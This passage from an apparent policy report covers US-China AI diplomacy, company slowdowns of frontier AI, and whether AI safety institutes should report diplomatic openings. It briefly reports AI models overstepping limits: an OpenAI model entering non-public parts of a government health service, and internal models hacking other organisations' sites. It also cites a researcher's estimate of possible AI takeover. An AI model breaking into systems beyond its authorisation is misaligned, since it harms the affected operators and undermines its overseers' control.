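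Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite the friction over chips. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had said beforehand that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

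The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him referring both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions". The first phrase could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the launch of a large operation. Either goes further than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But the report relies on Bessent's account and describes no way for either side to check compliance.

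### The channel's missing details

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. It added that they had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. Officials may have settled some of these points in private.

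Unwritten rules can make a hotline useless. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety at the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of the 2023 spy balloon incident. The US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line the two countries had set up for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

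The rules would have to settle when one government should alert the other to an AI incident. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could have alerted Beijing at once, before knowing whether the model had taken anything, or waited for the facts and risked Chinese officials discovering the intrusion first and mistaking it for an American attack. With a threshold agreed in advance, officials would know which to do.

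Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects the meeting to cover tariff cuts and the fate of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, but does not list AI as a topic. A definition of a reportable incident would be fairly easy to announce there. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI, so the two governments may prefer to announce sales of farm goods.

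### Who saw the opening

Many people saw this window, some quite early. On 13 May, before Trump and Xi had agreed to anything, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), which argued that talks might now succeed where earlier ones had failed. Singer wrote that there would never be a good time for American–Chinese diplomacy on AI, but that 2026 was "a much better time than 2024". Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* made a similar appeal.

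Others had already tested the idea on the Chinese side. Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe preparatory visits to Shanghai and Beijing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They tried out frameworks, looked for common ground on the risk of losing control of AI, and named a July conference in Shanghai as their next opportunity. Their work was close to the opportunity analysis that intelligence doctrine recommends, although the analysts were also advocates. On 3 September, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued for practical cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

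Proposals for the main term of the September agreement also existed well before the summit. Ruhl (2024) had proposed a hotline two years earlier in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argued that existing hotlines fell short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Godek and Elmgren made a more detailed proposal in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, modeled on a long-running forum in which the two countries' militaries discuss encounters at sea. The two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren thought such talks last when meetings are regular and the scope stays narrow.

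Kimmel had 13 experts rate 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in formal talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or on unofficial dialogues between experts. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

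In Kimmel's small panel, the people closest to AI safety saw more openings than the people who had negotiated with China. This suggests that AI warning institutions are not too pessimistic to notice windows, but the evidence is only suggestive because Kimmel recruited the panel from personal contacts and referrals. The specialists may have seen real opportunities that diplomats had grown too tired to look for, or they may have been about to report some windows that did not exist.

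The closest match to an opportunity report is *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Published shortly before the summit, it argued that there "might be an opening", gave the evidence for it and proposed five outcomes. "Pacing" means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops.

| Proposed for September | What the governments announced |
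|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | A channel for AI incidents |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI | None reported |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet in November |
| A declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | None reported |
| A statement by both presidents on loss of control and pacing | Separate announcements by each government, on the channel and the dialogue |

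The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called in its July plan for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) first reported. Here a warning institution did propose coordination, but its proposal was far more ambitious than anything either government was considering. Kimmel calls such scenarios "wide-eyed" and suspects that Beijing would see them as a covert way to contain China.

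So people reported this window and proposed terms while it was open. This counts against the third premise, that nobody else does so. Many of them worked at think tanks and universities. Government safety institutes would normally give such advice to ministers in private, so their public silence would not show that they missed the window.

### How much more was on offer

On one reading, governments used part of the window in September, taking the easiest items from the proposals and leaving others that were within reach. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts told CBS News that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but that new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

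The definition of a security threat is the best candidate for something left behind. Shortly before the summit, China's state broadcaster published a post asking for "a distinction between what constitutes a genuine security threat" and ordinary technological competition. Many observers took the post as a statement of Beijing's conditions. The Center for American Progress wanted the same distinction. The broadcaster also demanded that American rules bind American companies. The centre considered this condition mostly met, because Washington had already restricted the release of several American models while leaving Chinese open models alone.

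A single post is weak evidence of what Xi would have signed. Governments can also agree on a phrase but mean different things by it, as Kimmel warns about "secure and controllable" AI. For Beijing, controllable AI might mean technology that foreigners cannot interfere with.

The other reading is that little more was possible, mainly because of Trump, who had resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that AI was too important to their competition for them to take aggressive action together. Atlantic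 Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also says in its headline that they shouldn't be counted out.

On 8 September, Bessent gave a somewhat different reason from Trump's: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the real objection, it depends on what Beijing would do, whereas Trump's remark suggests he would want to race regardless.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose Washington values restraint by both countries at 3, a race between them at 1, and holding back alone at 0. The missing number is the value of racing while China holds back:

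- If it is 4, racing is better whatever China does, and no assurance from Beijing would help.
- If it is 2, Washington's best choice is to do what China does. Let *p* be the chance that China would hold back. Restraint is then worth 3*p* and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 50%.

In the second case, good evidence about Chinese intentions could be enough to open a window. The Center for American Progress noticed the same ambiguity in Bessent's remark. Bessent also may not have believed the reason he gave, and may have blamed China because that was the easiest answer.

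MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that rivals can agree most easily while neither knows who will win. Bessent said almost the opposite in May, that the US was able to talk because it was "in the lead". Kimmel thinks China dislikes negotiating from behind, and points to its apparent race for nuclear parity. A clear American lead could therefore make the US more willing to talk but China less willing to accept limits.

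Public evidence suggests that the US and Chinese governments had a real opportunity to set up a channel and a dialogue, and that they used it. They may have missed a chance to agree on thresholds for the channel in September, or only postponed it, since the talks continue. There was probably no real opportunity for a joint slowdown this year. If there was, the two governments are at fault for missing it, because outsiders had proposed the idea to them in writing.

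### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

The companies came closer to agreeing with one another, at least in public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

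OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. That month, both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. They paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

In early August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to slow AI development, starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later. In response to the worry about China, it argued that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy, since they train partly on the outputs of American models and may steal American methods. How far this would hold China back depends on how much of its progress comes from copying, which is hard to know from outside.

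In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said he was scaling back development at OpenAI. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," Altman wrote. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated these statements as new commitments by company leaders.

This closely resembles the invented case of Alder and Birch, the two companies that would each delay a launch if the other did. But Amodei and Altman said it publicly, so no institute had to connect two confidential remarks.

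Competition law was the obstacle instead. American law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint delay could look like such an agreement. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

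Whatever the courts decide, the lawsuit makes it risky for the companies to coordinate a slowdown. A chief executive who slows down alone cannot be sure that rivals will follow, but talking to them about it creates evidence for the plaintiffs. Only the government can remove this risk, either by granting a waiver or by explaining which conversations are legal. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would be a modest step, and the window for it may still be open.

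The window could also be a false one. Publicly supporting a slower pace commits a company to little, and both companies resumed training in the summer without any agreement. A chief executive may want rivals to slow down more than he wants to slow down himself. An evaluator with access to several companies might be able to tell whether the support is sincere, and any such evaluator may already have advised the government privately. But newspapers reported the main facts, along with a specific request. If there was a window, decision-makers knew about it and have not yet acted.

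Narrower coordination, between the US government and AI companies, has gone further. On 29 September, days after resisting new guardrails at the summit, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the companies. According to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the White House has since said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January.

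None of these steps slows any company down. But the companies accepted the same duties at the same time, which is coordination as this report defines it, and they did so under a president who distrusts regulation. Somebody in or around the White House found terms he would accept. Auditors familiar with the companies would also make a later agreement on the pace of development easier to check.

### What METR measured

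Negotiating over the speed of AI development requires measuring it. On 5 November, the independent evaluator METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

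Most readers took this as a warning. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put the real world five months ahead of their scenario, *AI 2027*. They all now expected that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company would at some point in 2027 do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

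The same measurement is also a reason to invest in safety now. Suppose a dangerous capability was 24 months away at the old pace, and a safety project takes 15 months. The project could then start as late as nine months from now. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the capability arrives in about 18 months and the project has to start within about three. If progress is twice as fast, the capability arrives in 12 months, and the project can finish in time only if someone slows development by at least three months.

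A funder who accepts these numbers should pay for quick projects immediately and be sceptical of slow ones. This conclusion is weaker if AI also speeds up safety research, as the companies hope, though Lifland calls their plans for this "nebulous".

METR's work therefore supplies two parts of an opportunity report, the evidence and some idea of how long a window may last. It also showed that a company would let outsiders measure its rate of progress, which any agreement on pacing would require. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could help other developers speed up, an objection that treaty inspectors would also face.

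On the four-way test, METR saw the acceleration and reported it within weeks. It is too early to tell whether funders and governments will respond with more money for safety.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to Amodei's September appeal. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than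 a few months apart.

Forecasters disagreed. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks.

The loss can be so small because research does not stop while a company waits. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its staff can go on using existing models to help with it. A simplified calculation, much cruder than a full forecasting model, shows the effect. If a new model would make research *r* times as fast, doing without it for *D* days costs

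*D* × (1 − 1/*r*)

days. With *D* at 42 and *r* at 1.06, the cost is about 2.4 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the cost would be 21 days. The estimate is therefore sensitive to how much each new model helps. It also depends on whether Anthropic or a rival would have reached the dangerous capability first, since a delay at one company does nothing to the others.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to study a different measure, Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training each new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are longer than the waits themselves, presumably because the wait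 applies to each new model, but they are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain from pacing.

Anthropic's delay is not coordination by the definition used here, because the company did not make it conditional on anyone else delaying. It resembles the unilateral concessions that Larson recommends for testing a rival's good faith. If OpenAI or Google is willing to match the delay, a window for coordination is open until Anthropic resumes in January. But if a company visibly followed Anthropic's lead, its announcement might be quoted in the antitrust case. As of early December, it is too soon to say whether this window exists or whether anyone has missed it.

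Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how valuable such a window would be. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes as though slowing down at home could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires international coordination. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If he is right, even a six-week delay that every American company matched would matter mainly because of how Chinese officials interpreted it.

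## Whether warning bodies should also report opportunities

Some of these windows are still open, and the institutes that test AI models could report on them. But even if warning institutions report too few windows, it may be better for them to report only threats and leave windows to others.

Evaluators would probably worry most about their reputation for neutrality. Companies voluntarily let the American centre, CAISI, test their models, and governments that disagree about regulation can all accept an international report that recommends no policies. An institute that promoted a joint delay might lose the trust of both companies and governments. Intelligence services have faced the same problem since the 1940s.

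### Kent and Kendall

Sherman Kent was a Yale historian who had helped run research for American wartime intelligence. After the war the State Department split his unit among its policy bureaus, and he resigned. According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent's 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* recommended a compromise in which analysts would belong to a separate organisation but work hard to learn what officials needed. If officials asked, analysts could compare courses of action "without indicating choice". Kent thought it more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policy than too close. But he feared that analysts who worked for policymakers would bend their conclusions to suit them, and he saw no administrative remedy for this.

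Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who had briefly run a branch of the CIA and its predecessor, reviewed the book that year. He accused Kent of a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction", as if the future were "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and analysts only had to read it out. Kendall wanted them to help elected leaders change events. For example, instead of predicting that Charles de Gaulle would take power in France within six months, an analyst should identify what would decide whether he did and how outsiders could affect it. Kendall also thought it self-defeating for analysts to ignore domestic politics and any American policy other than the current one.

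Britain's AI institute was founded to minimise surprise, a mission Kendall would have disliked. He would have wanted its staff to say which conditions would lead companies to accept a limit, and which of those conditions ministers could change.

The strict separation between analysts and policymakers that War on the Rocks attributes to Kent fits his later views better than his book. Kent ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967 and grew more wary of policymakers. He told a colleague that analysts who spent time with them would "begin to serve power rather than truth". In his last published words on the subject, he advised agencies to seek knowledge first, credibility second and influence third. An agency that tried too hard for influence could become "just another policy voice, and an unwanted one at that".

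After retiring, Kent gave lectures in which he distinguished warning from judging a rival's intentions. Davis reconstructs them from handwritten notes in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*. Kent thought analysts and officials were too distant and mistrusted each other on warning, and he recommended "more talk between the two", but he thought they could be too close when judging a rival's intentions. In September 1962 his analysts judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Four of the government's leading Soviet experts later told him they had believed the estimate. Because everyone agreed, hardly anyone questioned it until the missiles were discovered.

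Officials have to hear an opportunity report, believe it and act in time, which is harder if the evaluators work at a distance from them. But the report's central judgement is about what a rival would accept, and working closely with officials makes that judgement less reliable. Negotiators who have spent a year on a deal want to believe the other side, and an evaluator working beside them may start to believe it too. An institute could therefore talk often with negotiators about what they need and when, but ask somebody outside the negotiating team to judge whether the rival is willing.

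### When analysis becomes politics

In the 1980s Robert Gates, then head of CIA analysis, moved the agency somewhat closer to Kendall's position. He wanted every assessment to explain its implications for American policy, and preferably to highlight an opportunity or a threat. Experienced analysts in a course Davis was teaching regularly cited Kent as a reason to keep their distance from policymakers. By the early 1990s Davis saw a substantial change, but analysts still rarely pointed out what the United States could influence.

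In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Davis later defined an assessment as *politicised* if the analyst deliberately distorts facts or judgements to support or oppose a policy, or is so careless that the result is equally distorted. By this definition, an honest evaluation of options is not politicised. Kent's code, as Davis (2002) summarises it in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, also allowed analysts to help officials seize opportunities, provided the analysts had no policy agenda of their own.

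Davis has in mind only options for carrying out "an established general policy". The United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so an institute could suggest how to make it work without taking sides. But neither government has agreed to slow AI down, so an institute that reported an opening for a joint slowdown would be assuming an aim that its own ministers may reject, and they could fairly call that advocacy.

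Threat reports can look political too. One senior official complained that every assessment finding a flaw in a government initiative amounted to making policy, because it gave Congress a reason not to fund it. People who want to build AI faster may likewise not see an institute that reports only dangers as neutral.

Davis's definition does not solve the problem of confidentiality, however. A company that admits it would accept a delay reveals its bargaining position. If the institute passes this on to a minister, companies may stop confiding in its staff, even if the report is honest. The institute could ask for permission first and stay silent if the company refuses. It would leave some windows unreported, but keep the access it needs to find both windows and threats.

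### Duplication, inexperience, false hope and distraction

Diplomats and think tanks already look for openings. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of "Track Two" dialogues, in which American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of AI without representing their governments. Shortly before Xi's September visit, Campbell (2026) wrote in TIME, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but narrower cooperation might be possible. The German Marshall Fund also pointed to an opening in *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, so a safety institute that wrote a similar piece would have added little.

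This is a good reason for institutes not to write general reports about summits. But think tanks cannot report what companies tell only their evaluators. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, only the people testing the models had heard from both companies. An institute could have a duty to report the openings it learns about through its own access, and leave the rest to others.

Technical staff may also misjudge politics. Somebody who can tell whether a model writes working malware may not know whether a president can win support for an agreement at home. Inexperience might explain why the AI safety specialists in Kimmel's panel were more hopeful than the former officials. Davis thinks analysts can learn how Washington works, and should know as much about it as a national security correspondent does. They could start by inviting junior policy aides to regular "pizza lunches". Davis accepts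 that this would slow their study of foreign countries. Evaluators would have less time to test models, so it may be more efficient to divide the work. The evaluator would describe what is technically possible and what companies have said, and a diplomat would judge whether governments might agree.

False windows are a harder problem, partly because a rival can create them on purpose. A government that wants its competitors to slow down could hint that it would slow down too, and then carry on. Some invented numbers show how to guard against this. Suppose the chance that a rival is sincere is 20%. A sincere rival would make a friendly speech 90% of the time, and an insincere one 60% of the time, because speeches are cheap. After a friendly speech, the chance that the rival is sincere is

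(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

Suppose a rival lets foreign inspectors into a data centre, which a sincere rival would do 50% of the time and an insincere one 5%. The chance that the rival is sincere then rises from about 20% to about 71%. An opportunity report should therefore give most weight to actions that are hard to fake, and suggest a small first step before a large one.

Even a careful institute will sometimes be wrong. Kent said that if analysts raised a false alarm and then missed an important event, their credibility might be "cooked for good". An institute that announced an opportunity that didn't exist could lose credibility about dangers as well. This is probably the best argument for having different people report dangers and opportunities.

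Officials can also absorb only so much. Kent estimated that even a minor crisis in a small country could set perhaps 100 officials meeting, drafting and clearing cables. More reports would compete for the same people's time. But officials might find it easier to act on a report that pairs a danger with something they can do about it. An institute could also reserve opportunity reports for cases where somebody has to decide soon.

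Kent thought that in borderline cases analysts warn mainly because they dread missing something, so they "overvalue the ominous". If managers punished staff for every missed window of opportunity, staff might start to overvalue hopeful signs in the same way.

### Four arrangements

Institutes could report windows in at least four ways. The costs below are invented and assume that each employee costs £150,000 a year, including overheads.

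| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Objection it meets best | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paired section on openings in every risk report | £35,000 (five days' work on each of ten reports) | Duplication, since evaluators would use what only they know | Inexperience in politics |
| A separate opportunity desk | £600,000 (four staff) | Distraction, since threat analysts carry on as before | Duplication of work by diplomats and think tanks |
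| A standing link between institutes and negotiators | £300,000 (two staff on exchange) | Inexperience in politics | False hope, if both groups come to share it |
| Forecasting questions conditional on an agreement | £50,000 (question writing and prizes) | Loss of neutrality, since forecasters recommend nothing | Duplication, since most forecasters have no inside information |

All four are cheap for an institute with £66 million a year. The desk, for example, would take about 0.9% of that. The harm to the institute's reputation and the demands on senior staff's time matter more than the money.

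A section on opportunities would be easy to add alongside the one on risks, but if every report had to identify an opportunity, evaluators would soon fill the section with platitudes. They should be free to write that they found none. The section would also need a confidential version, since some findings, such as that two companies would each accept a delay, don't belong in a public report.

A separate desk could hire former diplomats, and its mistakes would do less damage to the people who report threats. But a desk that exists to find openings has a reason to keep finding them. It could limit this bias by publishing a probability with each report and checking its record every year.

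For the standing link, Davis suggests an old practice in which intelligence analysts spend a year or two in a policymaking office. They could also join for a week or a day when officials need their expertise. While there, they would work as part of the policy team, and nobody should present their work as an independent assessment. Davis has also proposed making the whole government responsible for warning, with policymakers helping analysts choose the topics and the signs to watch for, which would give policymakers more reason to trust the result. An AI institute could do the same for windows of opportunity, although a link to negotiators is of little use if no government has appointed any.

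Conditional forecasts could also help identify which agreements are worth pursuing. Forecasters could estimate how often the United States and China would alert each other to AI incidents in 2027 if they published a definition of an incident by March, and how often if they did not. A large difference might mean that the definition is worth pursuing, although governments that publish one may already be more cooperative. Most forecasts that assume an agreement could not be scored, because the agreement would not happen. If each of 20 agreements had a 10% chance of happening, only two of these forecasts could be scored on average.

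The standing link looks best for agreements between governments, because negotiators already know the politics and evaluators know what is technically feasible. For agreements between companies, a confidential paired section is probably enough. A separate desk is harder to justify while think tanks do much of the same work for free.

### An opportunity report for the Miami summit

The next meeting between Trump and Xi offers a way to try this out. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). An opportunity report written that day could propose that the two presidents settle the missing rules for the incident channel they agreed in September. For example:

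- Each government would alert the other within 24 hours of finding good evidence that an AI model from its territory had broken into a computer system in the other country without its operators' instructions.
- Each would name an office that answers at any hour, and the two offices would exchange a test message every month.
- An alert would not count as an admission of fault.

The phrase "without its operators' instructions" leaves out deliberate espionage, which neither government would report. The agreement would also have to be bilateral. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington planned to press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The wider summit may matter little anyway, since, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), the Americans had cut down its agenda and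 saw it as a backdrop for the Trump–Xi meeting.

There is fairly good evidence that Washington would accept such rules, which would not slow down any American company. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed the channel and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. In November, according to ChinaTechNews, Bessent said the two countries would need to deal with "new areas of risk management" as the technology advanced.

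The evidence about Beijing is thinner. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in September, and that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. That memorandum might serve as a model. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But speeches are easy to make, and the Chinese statement in September was only a page long.

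Several things could close the window. Without a leaders' meeting, officials would have less reason to hurry, and a dispute over the trade truce that expires in January could disrupt the talks. An AI-enabled attack that one country blamed on the other would make the rules more useful but harder to sign. A Chinese lead in AI might make the United States unwilling to talk. In May, Bessent doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Congress could also resist an agreement. In June, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

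Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would have to act first. Bessent has described He as China's designated official for AI talks, and said that the vice premier's absence from a G20 finance meeting limited what they could discuss there (IANS, *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails*). CAISSI would need to give Bessent's office a draft definition and a few test cases by Monday 7 December. Bessent would have to send He a proposed text by Wednesday and get an answer by Friday. If that proved impossible, the presidents could still announce a date in January by which their officials must agree.

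Suppose the chance of having a text ready in time is 40%, the chance that Washington would then accept it is 60%, and the chance that Beijing would accept it too is 50%. The overall probability is

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12%.

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. If the chance of success were 2% with no special effort, trying would add 10 percentage points, for a total of 12%. Many analysts would drop a prospect with such poor odds, but Davis notes that officials with a goal may keep going at odds of about one in four. The odds here might have been that good if somebody had drafted a text in October, with a 90% chance of having it ready and a 27% chance of success overall.

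Almost everything in this example comes from public sources, so a think tank could have written most of it. An institute would add the definition and the test cases. It knows how quickly a company can tell that its model has broken into something, so it can judge whether 24 hours is realistic.

Some signs suggest that the window of opportunity may not be real. The governments had still not published alert thresholds by mid-November, according to EconoTimes. They also have not explained how their understanding on military AI will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They may prefer announcements to rules. It would be a worse sign if officials had let November pass without the promised exchange on AI, if He stayed away from Miami, or if Beijing demanded looser chip controls in return for a definition. An easy test is to ask each government for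 the name and telephone number of the office that would receive an alert. If either cannot supply them by 11 December, Bessent's staff should drop the full text and ask only for the January deadline.
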